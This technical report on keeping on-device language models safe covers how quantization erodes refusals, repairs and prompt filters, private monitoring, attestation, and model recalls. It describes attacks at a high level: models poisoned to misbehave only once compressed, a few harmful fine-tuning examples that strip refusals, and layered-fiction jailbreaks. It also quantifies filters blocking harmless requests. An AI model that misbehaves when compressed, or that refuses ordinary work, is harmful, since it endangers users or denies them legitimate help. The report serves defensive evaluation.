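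The researchers first train a simple classifier for each layer of the model as it was before fine-tuning, to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones by their activations. These classifiers were more than 90% accurate in every layer. The researchers then compress the fine-tuned model one layer at a time, using 150 harmful prompts and 50 harmless ones. For harmless prompts, the compression keeps the layer's output close to what it was. For harmful prompts, it pushes the activations further onto the side that the classifier associates with harm, where the model had been more likely to refuse.

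The main test used Llama 2 7B Chat, fine-tuned on general instructions with 10% harmful examples mixed in.

| Version | Harmful answers | MMLU |
|---|---:|---:|
| Fine-tuned, not compressed | 44.2% | 48.3 |
| Q-realign, 8-bit weights and activations | 8.7% | 47.8 |
| Q-realign, 4-bit weights, 16-bit activations | 13.6% | 45.4 |
| Q-realign, 4-bit weights and activations | 2.9% | 28.4 |

The last row has the lowest rate of harmful answers, but only because the model had nearly stopped working. MMLU offers four choices per question, so guessing would score about 25, and Tan and colleagues report that the model's text had become less coherent. Reports of a fall in harmful answers after a repair should therefore include a usefulness score for the same build.

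At 8 bits, the repair also worked on Gemma 2 9B, where harmful answers fell from 67.1% to 4.0%, and on Qwen2.5 7B, where they fell from 60.4% to 5.8%. Each model lost at most about 2 points of usefulness.

A simpler technique, fine-tuning the model without a safety instruction and then adding one when people use it, came close to the 4-bit result. With this technique, the uncompressed Llama model gave harmful answers 15.0% of the time and scored 46.2 on MMLU, with no extra computing. A developer with a 4-bit model should try it first.

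Most app developers would not include harmful examples in their fine-tuning data on purpose. When the data contained none, the model gave harmful answers to only 3.1% of requests, and Q-realign reduced that to 0.8%. The large improvements came when the data contained harmful material, whether or not the developer knew.

### Leaving some weights uncompressed

Al Hakim and colleagues take a more direct approach, which they call critical weight protection. They measure each weight's sensitivity $I$, the average squared gradient, on harmful requests and on ordinary ones. The safety score is $I_{\text{safe}} - \beta I_{\text{gen}}$, so a weight scores highly if it matters more for safety than for general ability. They add a similar score for fairness, keep the top 60% of weights at 16 bits and compress the rest to 4 bits with AWQ.

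The table compares ordinary AWQ builds with protected ones on harmful requests in three languages. The figures are percentages of safe answers.

| Model | English | Korean | Arabic |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma 7B | 93.7 → 92.5 | 45.3 → 54.5 | 56.0 → 62.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.6 → 90.3 | 9.6 → 66.1 | 24.7 → 89.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 87.7 → 88.6 | 80.2 → 90.1 | 77.6 → 89.1 |

Protection alone cannot explain the Llama results. The original Llama gave safe answers to only 15.2% of the Korean requests, so a build that preserved its behavior perfectly would score about 15%, not 66%. Rounding the other 40% of the weights may have pushed the model toward refusal, although Kaya never saw a shift nearly this large. A difference in how the two builds were run could also be responsible. Until someone repeats the test with the same program and prompts for all three versions, the 51-point gain is not good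 evidence that the method protects refusals.

Protection made a smaller difference on another set of harmful requests, in English. Attack success fell from 9.0% to 7.3% for Llama and from 14.0% to 10.0% for Qwen, but rose from 8.7% to 9.3% for Gemma. Protection preserved usefulness on AlpacaEval, where a judge model compares each reply with one from an older model. That test is in English, so it wouldn't show whether Llama had started refusing harmless requests in Korean.

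The bigger drawback is size. With 60% of the weights at 16 bits and 40% at 4, the average is

$$0.6 \times 16 + 0.4 \times 4 = 11.2 \text{ bits per weight},$$

before adding scaling factors or a record of which weights are which. A 3-billion-weight model would take 4.2 GB, compared with 1.5 GB at 4 bits and 3 GB at 8. Most audits found that 8-bit compression barely affects refusal, so an ordinary 8-bit build is smaller and probably just as faithful to the original. Protecting only 20% of the weights brings the average down to 6.4 bits, or 2.4 GB. Llama's attack success on the English requests was 6.7% at that setting, but its SafetyBench score fell from 76.5% to 73.8%. Mixed precisions are also awkward for a phone's processor.

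Chen and colleagues use the same idea when they apply Q-resafe to AWQ, which involves no further training. They keep the safety-critical weights at 16 bits, so their result has the same size problem. Under one sampling setting, the original Llama 2 answered 25.1% of harmful requests, the AWQ build 42.4% and the protected build 25.0%. (Their text compares the 42.4% with 29.8%, which comes from a different setting. With the settings matched, AWQ's damage is about 17 points, not 13.)

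### Whether the repairs would work on a phone

All four groups tested models with at least 7 billion weights, about twice as many as a current flagship phone can comfortably hold at 4 bits per weight. The experiments don't show whether smaller models are harder or easier to repair. They may be harder because they have less spare capacity and often make more decisions between nearly tied options, or easier because each training run takes less compute.

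The formats are a poor match too. None of the groups tested the GGUF files that many people run on phones and laptops, or Apple's 2-bit format. AWQ suits small devices, but the protected AWQ builds lose most of its memory savings. Compressing activations to 4 bits, as Wee and colleagues do, helps only on a processor that can calculate at that precision. Q-realign with 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations is closest to ordinary phone use, but it was less effective in that setting than at 8 bits.

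Q-resafe looks like the best candidate for repairing a system model, because the repaired build stays in its low-precision format. Apple or Google would have the original model, the safety prompts and more than enough computing power. Someone who downloads open weights and makes a new build starts from the original, so a repair to another build does not carry over. In either case, the developer has to test the repaired build itself, because the repair changes the pattern of errors.

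### Filtering prompts before they reach the model

A filter on the phone can stop a harmful request whether the model's refusals failed because of rounding, extra training or sabotage. In *LiteLMGuard*, Nakka, Dani and colleagues (2025) designed one with sabotage in mind. They cite research showing that an attacker can prepare a model that behaves well at 16 bits and badly once compressed. The attacker could then post the model online. Someone who downloads it may have no safe version to compare it with, so the filter can't depend on the model.

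LiteLMGuard is a small classifier that sorts each prompt into "answerable" or "not answerable" before the main model receives it. It is built on ELECTRA, a language model with 15 million weights that classifies text instead of writing it. Nakka and colleagues trained it on a balanced set of harmless and harmful prompts, which they built with help from GPT-4o. LiteLMGuard classified 97.75% of its test prompts correctly, ahead of six other small classifiers.

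They then tried the filter on phones with seven compressed models, including versions of Gemma, Llama 3.2 and Phi. Without the filter, Phi-2, RedPajama and InternLM 2.5 answered more than 80% of direct harmful requests. With it, unsafe answers fell by about 87% on average across the seven models.

| Phone | Average delay per prompt |
|---|---:|
| OnePlus 12 | 132–143 ms |
| Pixel 8 | about 155 ms |
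| Samsung S21 | 105–136 ms |

A delay this short is easy to accept when the answer takes several seconds. The filter identified about 94% of harmful prompts, second only to Google's ShieldGemma in a comparison with much larger guard models from Meta and Google that ran on servers. Those models had at least 7 billion weights, so at 4 bits per weight they would need at least 3.5 GB, more than the free memory on the 8 GB phone that Shekar and colleagues measured.

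But the 94% was measured only on harmful prompts, so a filter that blocked everything would score 100%. The same problem affects LiteLMGuard's perfect result against DeepInception, a jailbreak that hides a request inside layers of fiction. The classifier may have recognized the harm, or it may reject any prompt written in that style. Sending it harmless requests in the same style would show which explanation is right. Kaya used this kind of check to test whether a compressed model had become more cautious.

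The original test set included harmless prompts. The published error rates are 1.61% and 2.92%, and which one is the false-alarm rate depends on which class counts as positive. These percentages are consistent with a test set of 488 prompts, with 4 mistakes of one kind and 7 of the other. With so few mistakes, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 6%, even for prompts like those in the test. The rate could be higher for real messages, which contain slang, typing errors and pasted news articles.

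A prompt filter also can't catch a bad answer to a harmless prompt. It should allow a request to summarize a message or explain a medical term, but the model may then invent a stereotype or give the wrong definition. Apple and Google also check the model's output, which could catch some of these failures. However, the app must then either hide the answer until the check is finished or show text that it may have to withdraw.

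### The cost of a filter over a day

Suppose someone makes 50 harmless requests a day and the filter wrongly blocks 2% of them. On average, that person loses one request a day:

$$50 \times 0.02 = 1.$$

If a filter wrongly blocks 2% of harmless requests, a user who sends 50 of them a day has about a 64% chance ($1 - 0.98^{50}$) of at least one false alarm that day. At LiteLMGuard's two published error rates, the user would get an average of 0.8 or 1.5 false alarms a day. Adding an output filter that makes independent mistakes at the same 2% rate would almost double the number of harmless requests blocked.

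The delay matters much less. At 135 milliseconds per prompt, 50 requests add under 7 seconds a day.

Larger filters need more memory. Stored at 16 bits, LiteLMGuard's 15 million weights take 30 MB, plus some working memory. Apple's safety process used 0.7 GiB on the laptop that Simon examined. A developer could use that 0.7 GiB to add 1.5 billion weights at 4 bits to the main model, which might make it noticeably better. Apple's filters also handle images and several languages, so LiteLMGuard isn't a direct substitute for them.

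False alarms are the hardest drawback to reduce, because harmful requests are rare. If 100 of every 100,000 requests are harmful, a filter that catches 94% of those and wrongly blocks 2% of the rest would stop 94 harmful requests and 1,998 harmless ones, so more than 95% of its blocks would be mistakes. This may be why developers on Apple's forum complained about blocked news articles and camping questions.

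To cut false alarms to one a month for the same person, the filter would have to wrongly block no more than about one in 1,500 harmless requests. Showing that a filter is that accurate would require testing it on around 4,500 varied harmless prompts without a single false alarm. LiteLMGuard's test set had fewer than 250 harmless prompts. Developers would learn more from a large set of ordinary requests, which would be cheap to collect, than from another set of harmful ones.

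### An owner can remove the filter

The main objection to local filters is that a determined phone owner can alter the app or run the model's weights without the filter. LiteLMGuard's test app had a setting to turn the filter off so that Nakka and colleagues could compare results with and without it. Hardware that protects model files can make them harder to copy, but it can't stop the owner from downloading a different model.

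Someone who can remove a filter can probably also remove the refusals from repaired weights. Chen and colleagues trained the uncompressed Llama 2 on ten harmful examples, and the success rate of attacks rose from 0.3% to 50.0%. With 100 examples, it reached 80.3%. Neither a filter nor a repair is a serious obstacle to a skilled person who wants harmful answers.

A filter on a phone can be useful even if an expert could remove it in an hour, because most of the people a phone model could harm have no wish to disable its safeguards. A child, a person in distress, or someone who wants first-aid advice will use the assistant as it came. An owner whose email contains hidden instructions is the intended victim and wants the filter to work. On a phone managed by a school or an employer, the user may not be able to change the software. The filter can protect all of these people.

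This reply is convincing about who could benefit, but the trials don't yet show that these people do. Nakka and colleagues tested their filter on requests for harmful instructions, many of them from benchmarks built to imitate deliberate misuse, which is what a removable filter is worst at preventing. A better trial would use messages from people in distress, requests from children and emails with hidden instructions, along with many more ordinary requests.

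On an ordinary user's phone, the app's developer is more likely than the owner to remove a filter. A developer can leave one out to save memory or, as with Apple's permissive setting, turn it off because it blocks too many harmless requests. Reducing false alarms therefore also helps keep filters in place, because false alarms are the best reason developers have for switching them off.

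## Monitoring a model whose conversations stay on the phone

When conversations stay on the phone, Apple and Google can't search logs for harmful or false answers. They can still learn about failures from reports users choose to send, from anonymous counts, and from test prompts that contain no private text.

### What users and developers report

Google relies on user reports for Scam Detection, a safety feature in its Messages app. *New AI-Powered Scam Detection Features to Help Protect You on Android* describes a model on the phone that looks for suspicious patterns in a conversation and warns the user, who can dismiss the warning. Google told The Stack that it refines its models only with messages that users have flagged. These reports should reveal many false alarms, because users see the warnings and often know the sender. Users won't report a scam that fools both them and the model,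 at least until they have lost money.

False answers are harder for users to report. Pandey and colleagues found that confident wrong answers from Apple's model look almost exactly like right ones. They did not test real users, and someone who knows the subject might still spot a mistake. But the number of reports probably depends more on how noticeable a fault is than on how common it is.

Apple also lets app developers send it a full record of a failure. Apple's *logFeedbackAttachment(sentiment:issues:desiredOutput:)* describes a file that holds the session transcript, a rating, a list of issues and, optionally, the answer the developer wanted. If an error occurred, the file also includes the text the system rejected. The developer saves the file and submits it by hand. Apple's framework team tells developers in *Foundation Models* that it "can hardly take any action" without the transcript.

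These files let Apple study a failure in detail, but a developer has to notice it first. A transcript may also contain a user's private words, so a developer should ask the user before sending it. In the same forum, one developer reports sending 11 files after Apple's server model refused to extract facts from pages about sunken warships. Another sent eight about refusals to explain songs, including Elton John's "Tiny Dancer". The first developer also mentions in passing that, with the permissive setting, the on-device model never refused the shipwreck task but made up facts. Making up facts is arguably worse than refusing, but all 11 files were about refusals.

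### Counting filter blocks without identifying anyone

A phone could count the errors that apps receive when Apple's guardrails block something, and send the count to the maker. But even a report showing only that the filter blocked something that week is sensitive if the maker can link it to a person.

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much anyone can learn about one person from a report or a total. Its simplest form is randomized response, in which the phone randomizes its report before sending it. Each week, the phone flips a virtual coin. On heads, it truthfully reports whether the filter blocked something. On tails, it flips again and reports "yes" for heads and "no" for tails, regardless of what happened. A phone whose filter blocked something therefore reports "yes" 75% of the time, and a phone whose filter didn't reports "yes" 25% of the time, so the maker can't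 tell whether a particular "yes" is true.

Across many phones, the maker can subtract the randomness. If a share $p$ of phones had a block, the expected share $q$ that report "yes" is

$$q = 0.25 + 0.5\,p, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = \frac{q-0.25}{0.5}.$$

Suppose 100,000 phones report and 26,000 of them send "yes". Then $q$ is 0.26 and the estimate of $p$ is 2%, with a 95% margin of error of about half a percentage point. That is accurate enough to notice if an update doubled the number of phones with a block.

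The strength of the protection is usually written as $\varepsilon$. A report can be at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times as likely from a phone with a block as from a phone without one, and vice versa. Here the ratio is 0.75 / 0.25 = 3, so $\varepsilon = \ln 3 \approx 1.1$. A smaller $\varepsilon$ means more privacy and more noise. Repeated reports weaken the protection. Ten weekly reports, each with fresh coin flips, could raise the ratio to $3^{10}$, or 59,049.

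A system therefore needs a limit on total privacy loss. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026), a proposal for running models on edge devices, includes one. The proposed software would add noise to each measurement, send reports in batches of at least 1,000 and stop when the privacy budget ran out. It would collect how often a model loads, how fast it runs, how long the queries are and how users rate it, but never the text. These figures would reveal a slow or unpopular model, but could miss one that gave fluent but dangerous advice.

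Randomized response also hides rare failures. If a fault affected 10 of the 100,000 phones, it would add about five "yes" reports to the roughly 25,000 expected without the fault, and chance alone can move that total by about 270 either way. The maker would need reports from around 290 million phones to distinguish a failure rate of one in 10,000 from zero.

Adding noise once, to the total, is far more accurate. One phone can change the total by at most 1, so with $\varepsilon$ at 1.1 the published figure would be within 3 of the true one 95% of the time, and 10 affected phones would stand out. But something has to add up the true answers first, and users have to trust it. Google Research's *Toward provably private insights into AI use* describes a system in which phones encrypt their data and specify which processing steps the server may apply. Protected hardware on the server runs those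 steps and releases only noisy results. Google has used this system, which includes a language model, to study how people use its Recorder app. Google Research's *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* lists Recorder and the Gboard keyboard among the products that use private totals, and describes cryptographic protocols as an alternative to protected hardware.

The same design could be used for safety. A language model inside the protected server could label replies as harmful or harmless, and the maker would see only the count. This would catch some harmful replies that the phone's own filter had missed. But conversations would leave the phone, even if no person could read them, and the accuracy of the count would depend on the accuracy of the labels.

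Apple has used private counts to find faults. MacRumors' *Here's How Apple Improves the iOS and Mac User Experience* (2017) reports that they helped Apple identify websites that used too much power or memory in its Safari browser. *Understanding Aggregate Trends for Apple Intelligence Using Differential Privacy* describes how Apple extends the technique to its AI features, for users who agree to share device analytics. MacStories reported that Apple had so far used it only for Genmoji, its custom emoji, and planned to extend it to its writing tools and other features. These published uses are meant to improve features, and neither Apple nor Google appears to have published a private count of harmful answers, although either may collect one.

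Even an exact count of filter blocks would be hard to interpret. In *Error with guardrailViolation and underlyingErrors*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, the system reported a prompt as possibly unsafe when the actual problem was that one of the filter's files was missing from the phone. Grim news could also raise the count, and a broken filter could lower it.

A maker would learn more by counting blocked outputs separately. These are replies that the output filter stopped after the request had passed the input filter. If they became more common after a model update while the filters stayed the same, the update probably made the model more likely to give harmful replies. The count would still leave out harmful replies that the output filter let through.

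A phone could also ask the model the same question several times and count how often the replies disagree. This was the most effective check for invented answers in Pandey and colleagues' tests. On factual questions, agreement among five replies separated right answers from wrong ones with a score of 0.75, where 0.5 is guessing, while the model's stated confidence scored 0.53. The phone could repeat a small sample of its questions while charging and report only how often the replies disagreed. This would miss any mistake the model makes consistently.

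### Nexus and remote test jobs

Test prompts avoid the privacy problem because the maker writes them. If the phone runs them itself, the maker can read every reply in full without learning anything about the owner.

Nexus, the system that Shekar and colleagues presented in November 2026, works this way. It consists of a server and apps for phones and computers. A remote test has five steps:

1. A researcher, or the server itself, creates a job for a registered device. The job names a model and lists prompts, with expected answers if there are any.
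2. The phone, which asks the server for work at short intervals, collects the job.
3. The phone downloads the model and checks that the file is the right one.
4. The phone runs the prompts on its own copy and records the speed, the delay before the first token and the battery temperature. It marks each answer by searching for the expected words or pattern.
5. The phone sends the answers, marks and measurements back, and the server uses them in later recommendations. For example, it stops recommending a build that failed to load on that device.

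Shekar and colleagues tested an 8-bit build of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a model with 0.8 billion weights, on one POCO F6 phone. They also ran the same file on a server and used no random sampling on either machine.

| Test | Questions | Right on phone | Right on server | Same mark on both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MMLU, general knowledge | 60 | 24 | 22 | 58 |
| ARC-Challenge, science | 40 | 23 | 24 | 39 |
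| GSM8K, school mathematics | 40 | 13 | 15 | 36 |
| HumanEval, programming | 40 | 10 | 12 | 38 |
| Total | 180 | 70 | 73 | 171 |

Only the phone was right in three of the nine disagreements, and only the server was right in the other six, a split that could easily be chance. The phone and server agreed on 97 of 100 questions in the two tests with single-letter answers and on 74 of 80 in the two with longer answers. Refusals and harmful replies are also longer texts, so agreement on a safety test might be closer to the lower rate.

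The phone's speed changed much more than its answers did. Speed fell from 31.2 to 21.4 tokens per second over the run as the battery warmed from 33 to 43 °C. Part of this drop occurred because the later tasks needed longer answers, but speed also fell from 26.0 to 15.4 tokens per second in a comparison with identical prompts and settings, a slowdown that a server test would not have revealed.

"Safety" in Nexus mostly means not overloading the device, although the server also checks a model's source and license before recommending it. None of the tests look for harmful text. Shekar and colleagues plan to test whether hidden instructions can mislead the agents that choose models, but not whether they can mislead the model on the phone. No published work appears to have used a loop like this to look for harmful behavior in on-device models, and no phone maker documents doing so.

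Adapting it would take modest changes. Searching for expected words works for arithmetic but badly miscounted refusals in the audits of compressed models, so the phone should send its replies to a stronger model for grading. The running time is manageable. At 21 tokens per second, 400 prompts with 128-token replies would take one phone about 40 minutes, or about six seconds each if split among 400 phones. Owners would have to agree to the testing, since their phones might generate unpleasant text.

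The close match between a file's behavior on a phone and on a server also limits what remote tests can add, because a maker can find most faults in the laboratory. Remote tests are more useful for conditions that vary between phones, such as the region setting, the filters and any missing files. The phone with the incomplete filter would have failed such a test on the first harmless prompt. But remote tests use only the prompts that the maker thought of, and they don't show how often real users run into a fault.

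Outside researchers can send the model prompts that Apple didn't choose, using the access Apple gives to app developers. AI Forensics found the biased summaries this way. Pandey and colleagues have released their questions and code, so anyone could repeat their audit after each system update, as long as they record the version. These audits don't cover Apple's own features, which use adapters closed to outsiders. Pandey and colleagues call this an accountability gap, because Apple publishes results for a version that nobody else can test. Apple opened the framework so that developers could build apps, and the researchers did these audits on their own initiative.

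### Checking that the phone still runs the tested model

A test result is useful only if the phone still has the model that the maker tested. Karamat and Chamon (2026) found in *How Fragile Is On-Device Language Model Safety?* that small changes to stored weights can weaken a model's refusals.

The standard check is a hash, a short value computed from the file that changes if anyone alters a single weight. Nexus downloads each model from Hugging Face in a specific version that its developers have inspected, compares the file's SHA-256 hash with the published one, and deletes the file if they differ. The Android and desktop apps repeat the check on models that arrive with a remote job. A digital signature also protects against an attacker who replaces both the file and its published hash, because the maker signs the hash with a secret key that the attacker doesn't have.

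Both checks show only that the model is the expected file, not that it is safe. A maker would also need to check the filters, the adapters and the chat template. A check at download doesn't help if an attacker alters the weights later, or controls the operating system and makes it report the right hash while running something else.

Attestation uses protected hardware or software to confirm what a phone is running. An unofficial guide by aospbooks describes how Android does this for protected virtual machines, which are sealed-off computers simulated inside the phone. A small virtual machine first proves to a remote server that it runs on a genuine device. It then checks that the other protected machines on the phone are running the expected code. *Efficient Attestation Framework for Billion-scale On-device LLMs* (2025) presents a method for checking the language model itself. The method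 resisted attempts to replace or forge models from the Llama, Qwen and Phi families. A maker could combine attestation with remote test jobs to stop an altered phone from returning faked results.

### AISeal and TZ-LLM

In October 2026 Google introduced AISeal, an enclave (a sealed area that the rest of the phone can't read) for AI features on Android. *Android's Next-Gen Enclave for On-Device AI* (Ang and Jiang, 2026) explains that AISeal uses a protected virtual machine. A hypervisor, a layer of software beneath the operating system, keeps that machine's memory separate, so personal data should stay unreadable even if an attacker takes over Android completely.

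Several services can share the enclave, which is meant to save memory and battery power. A database inside it stores personal information. An assistant could search the database, have a model summarize the user's schedule, and release only the final answer. Only the database has a working reference version. Running models inside the enclave depends on "future integrations" with AICore, so AISeal does not yet protect Gemini Nano's weights from tampering.

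Google's *Android Security* reports that the hypervisor has achieved SESIP Level 5, a security certification that no other software system designed for mass-market electronics had reached. This is good evidence that the virtual machines are isolated, but not evidence about what a model inside one would write. Farina, Della Corte and colleagues point out in *AnBridge* that moving AI software into these virtual machines is also difficult, because they require a different way of programming.

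TZ-LLM, a research system from November 2025, was built to stop people from stealing a company's model. It uses TrustZone, a feature of Arm chips that divides the processor and memory into a normal world, where the operating system and apps run, and a secure world that they can't read. TZ-LLM stores the model file encrypted and decrypts it only in the secure world, where the model runs.

An 8-bit build of Llama 3 8B needs about 8 GB of memory, which is too much for a phone to reserve permanently for the secure world. If the secure world requests the memory only when the user asks something, freeing the space, reading and decrypting the file, and other preparations add 11.6 seconds before the model can start. TZ-LLM shortens this delay by loading the weights in the order the model uses them and starting to compute before they have all loaded. It also keeps some of the first weights in memory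 between requests if there is room.

The secure and normal worlds both need the chip's AI processor, which causes another problem. The processor's normal driver has about 60,000 lines of code, and every line added to the secure world could introduce a weakness. TZ-LLM puts only a driver of about 1,000 lines in the secure world, to run the secure jobs, and leaves scheduling to the normal driver.

The protection delayed the first token by 5.2% to 28.3% on average, depending on the model and the task, and slowed the rest of the answer by 1.3% to 4.9%, compared with running the same models in the normal world with the same loading method. If the first token normally took two seconds, the user would wait an extra 0.1 to 0.6 seconds. These delays are acceptable, although the researchers measured them on an Orange Pi, a small single-board computer, rather than on a phone.

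Keeping weights in the secure world should also stop other software from altering them while the model runs. Encryption alone doesn't prove that nobody has swapped the stored file for an older one. A maker who wants that assurance should also have the secure world check the file's signature and version number.

### Privacy and oversight

AISeal's outbound controls would stop a malicious app from reading someone's calendar, but they would also stop Google from finding out that the assistant had summarized the calendar wrongly. Stronger isolation gives a model's maker less information about the model's mistakes.

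There is a strong privacy case for keeping conversations on the phone. A phone holds messages, health records and photographs, and people ask an assistant things that they wouldn't tell a friend. *On-Device AI Against Scams* (Geewax and de Andrés, 2026) describes a project by Google DeepMind and a Singapore government agency that uses small Gemma models to detect scams in private chats without sending data to the cloud. Many people would refuse such a service if it sent every chat to a company or a government. Apple lets a phone fetch a ready-made image from its servers without revealing which image it fetched. A maker that collected only "suspicious" conversations would still mostly collect innocent ones, because harmful requests are rare and most of the requests that filters block are harmless. Hackers could steal those records, and courts could demand them.

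The strongest safety reason for monitoring is to catch the model's mistakes, since a criminal gains little from a small model. A fault in a system model reaches every phone with the same build and can harm people who never used the model. If the maker can't see failures, it can easily mistake a lack of complaints for evidence of safety.

Makers can avoid much of the conflict between monitoring and privacy, because they usually need to know how often a failure happens and can measure that without reading anyone's messages. Test prompts reveal nothing about users, and totals with random noise added reveal very little. Privacy is a good reason for Apple and Google not to read conversations, but it doesn't explain why they publish no failure rates for their own test prompts.

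Some failures would still go undetected. Suppose a distressed person talks to an assistant for an hour and its replies slowly get worse. No single message triggers the filter, no test set contains that conversation, and the person is unlikely to file a report. A cloud company might find the conversation in its logs, but a phone maker almost certainly would never see it.

After an incident, a record of local conversations kept under the user's control could let the user, or a family after a death, show an investigator what the model wrote. One developer in *Foundation Models* exported a similar record, an Apple Intelligence Report, from an iPhone. It showed when a request had failed and that the request had gone to Apple's servers. A controlling partner or a thief could also read a record of conversations, so users would need to be able to switch it off and delete it.

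## Updating, switching off and withdrawing a model after sale

When a maker learns of a fault in a model, it has to fix the phones that people already own. Withdrawing the model only stops further supply, so those phones need a recall, in which someone removes, replaces or disables the copies already in use. The speed of a recall depends on who controls the copy and when the phone next installs an update.

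### Who can change the model

| Model | Who can push a change | What the user has to do | Going back to the old version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's system model | Apple | Install an operating-system update | Apple describes no way to do this |
| Gemini Nano on Android | Google, through AICore | Nothing | Possible for up to three days if the update fails |
| Gemini Nano in Chrome | Google | Start the browser | Google would have to send the old model again |
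| App-bundled model | The app's developer | Update or open the app | The developer can release the old weights again |
| Downloaded open weights | Nobody | Find and download a new file | The user can keep any version |

Apple updates its model through operating system updates. Apple's *Foundation Models updates* tells app developers that the model changes when a person installs iOS 26.4, and again with iOS 27. Someone who puts off the update keeps the old model.

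Apple can also fix security flaws more quickly through Background Security Improvements, small patches that phones install automatically by default between ordinary updates. Apple's *Background Security Improvements support* lists the Safari browser, the WebKit software beneath it and other system libraries as examples, but doesn't mention the language model or its filters. Apple might still be able to fix a filter this way, since Simon found that the filters run separately from the model. But only phones with the latest version of the operating system receive these patches, so people who are slow to update would miss them too.

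On Android, Google can replace Gemini Nano without updating the whole operating system. AICore downloads the new model in the background and keeps the old one for up to three days. According to Google's *About Android AICore*, this lets the phone switch back instantly if the update "encounters an error". 9to5Google's *Google explains why Android AICore occasionally takes up more storage* (2026) reports that Google published the explanation after users noticed AICore taking up extra storage.

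The three-day copy is useful if the new model won't load, but it offers little protection against a model that loads normally and writes false or harmful text. People are unlikely to notice such a fault, report it and convince Google of it within three days. After that, Google would have to send gigabytes of data again to restore the old version.

Desktop Chrome has its own copy of Gemini Nano, which takes up to 4 GB according to Thurrott's *Google Clarifies How Chrome’s Built-In AI Features Use Local Storage*. Google's *Model management in Chrome* (2025) says that the browser checks for a new version each time it starts and downloads the whole model again for every update. A browser left open for weeks may therefore keep an old model all that time. But Chrome checks for new adapters daily, so Google could probably correct a single feature faster than the underlying model.

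Users won't know when Chrome has updated its language model, according to Google's Thomas Steiner in an exchange on a developer mailing list (Ellis and Steiner, 2025). Google also deliberately hides the version number from websites, so a web developer whose feature starts malfunctioning can't record which version each visitor has.

Chrome can also delete the model, even in the middle of a session. It does so when disk space runs low, when an employer's policy turns the feature off, or when the device has failed other requirements for 30 days. Users originally had less control over the model than the browser did. In *How to disable the browser from downloading model files*, Steiner and vvanglro hulk (2025) discuss a model folder that came back after the user deleted it and switched off every related setting. In February 2026, Google began offering users a setting that removes the model and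 stops further downloads.

To change a model bundled with an app, the developer normally releases a new version of the app and waits for people to install it. If the app downloads its weights separately, it can fetch new ones the next time it is online. Changing the prompts is quicker than changing the weights. Apple's *Updating prompts for new model versions* suggests that developers keep prompts on a server, so that the app fetches the latest ones when it opens and the developer can reverse a bad change. A developer could use the same connection to turn off a faulty feature within hours, but only if the app already has a switch for this.

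The maker of an open-weight model can delete the file from its page and publish a corrected one, but it cannot update or remove copies that people have already downloaded. Each user must hear about the fault and replace the file. Compressed builds published by other people also keep the fault until those publishers make new ones from the corrected original. Many of these publishers have no duty to do so and may have lost interest in the model.

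### How quickly iPhone owners install updates

Apple delivers its model with iOS, so the rate at which people update iOS indicates how quickly a new model or filter could reach them. Apple estimates this rate from devices that use the App Store on a particular day, while the analytics company TelemetryDeck uses devices that run its customers' apps.

| Version | Days after release | Share of devices | Counted by |
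|---|---:|---:|---|
| iOS 26 | 150 | 66% | Apple |
| iOS 26 | 265 | 79% | Apple |
| iOS 27 | 16 | about 16% | TelemetryDeck |
| iOS 27 | 47 | about 36% | TelemetryDeck |
| iOS 27 | 80 | 60.7% | TelemetryDeck |

The first two figures come from 9to5Mac's *Are people updating to iOS 26?* (2026) and MacRumors' *Apple Reveals How Many iPhones Were Running iOS 26 Before WWDC* (2026). The next two come from TelemetryDeck's *iOS Versions Market Share in 2026* (2026). The latest, from December 3, comes from Vaculík's *iOS 27 přebírá vedení. Na většině iPhonů už vystřídal předchozí generaci* (2026). On that date, 32.3% of devices still had iOS 26.

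These totals include many iPhones that are too old to run Apple's model. Among iPhones introduced in the previous four years, 74% had iOS 26 after 150 days and 86% after 265 days, so phones that can run the model probably update somewhat faster than the totals in the table.

The TelemetryDeck figures give a rough idea of how long a fault would last if Apple fixed it only in iOS 27. If the share of devices running iOS 27 rose in a straight line between measurements, the average device spent about 55 of the first 80 days without it. Apple caused some of this delay by listing iOS 27 under "Also Available" from its release on September 14 until October 8, when Apple began promoting it as the main update.

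Smaller updates spread faster. In TelemetryDeck's *iOS Minor Versions Market Share in 2026* (2026), iOS 26.4 had a share of more than 55% in the first half of May, but by the end of the month iOS 26.5 had overtaken it with more than 47%. Version 26.5 later reached almost 80%. A maker that needs to fix a model quickly should therefore put the fix into a small update for each version still in use. Apple does this for security flaws. MacRumors reports that in late October 2026 Apple patched iOS 18 and iOS 26 alongside iOS 27. Apple has not promised developers that it will do the same for a faulty model.

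### The false news summaries

In December 2024, some people read in an Apple notification summary that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing UnitedHealthcare's chief executive, had shot himself. The summary appeared to come from the BBC, which had not reported this. Willison (2024), in *BBC complains to Apple over misleading shooting headline*, also mentions that Apple's feature shortened a New York Times headline about an arrest warrant for Benjamin Netanyahu to "Netanyahu arrested". Willison believed that Apple's 3-billion-weight model wrote these summaries on the phone.

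| Date | Event | Days since the complaint |
|---|---|---:|
| By December 14, 2024 | The BBC complains to Apple | 0 |
| January 2025 | Apple replies and promises clearer labels | at least 18 |
| By January 16, 2025 | Apple decides to suspend news summaries | 33 |
| January 27, 2025 | Apple releases iOS 18.3 with the summaries off | 44 |
| September 15, 2025 | Apple releases iOS 26 with the summaries back | 275 |

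Apple first proposed making it clearer that AI had written the summaries. Critics thought this far too little, according to the BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*, and they had a point, since a label does not correct a false headline. Apple then suspended the summaries for all news and entertainment apps, first in a test version and then, Android Authority reports, for all users with iOS 18.3.

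The decision became public 33 days into the 44-day period, and a cloud company could have taken just as long to decide. Running the model on the phone explains at most the remaining 11 days, plus the time people took to install the update. Phones that stayed on iOS 18.2 presumably kept summarizing the news, although their owners could turn the feature off in the settings.

The switch-off was crude because Apple applied it to whole categories of apps. 9to5Mac found that Disney+, Shazam and YouTube had lost their summaries, which seem unlikely to have done harm. But the same model would still have summarised a headline that a friend pasted into a chat. Apple kept summaries for other apps and put them in italics. According to the release notes quoted by MacTrast, people who had opted in would get news summaries again once the feature became available.

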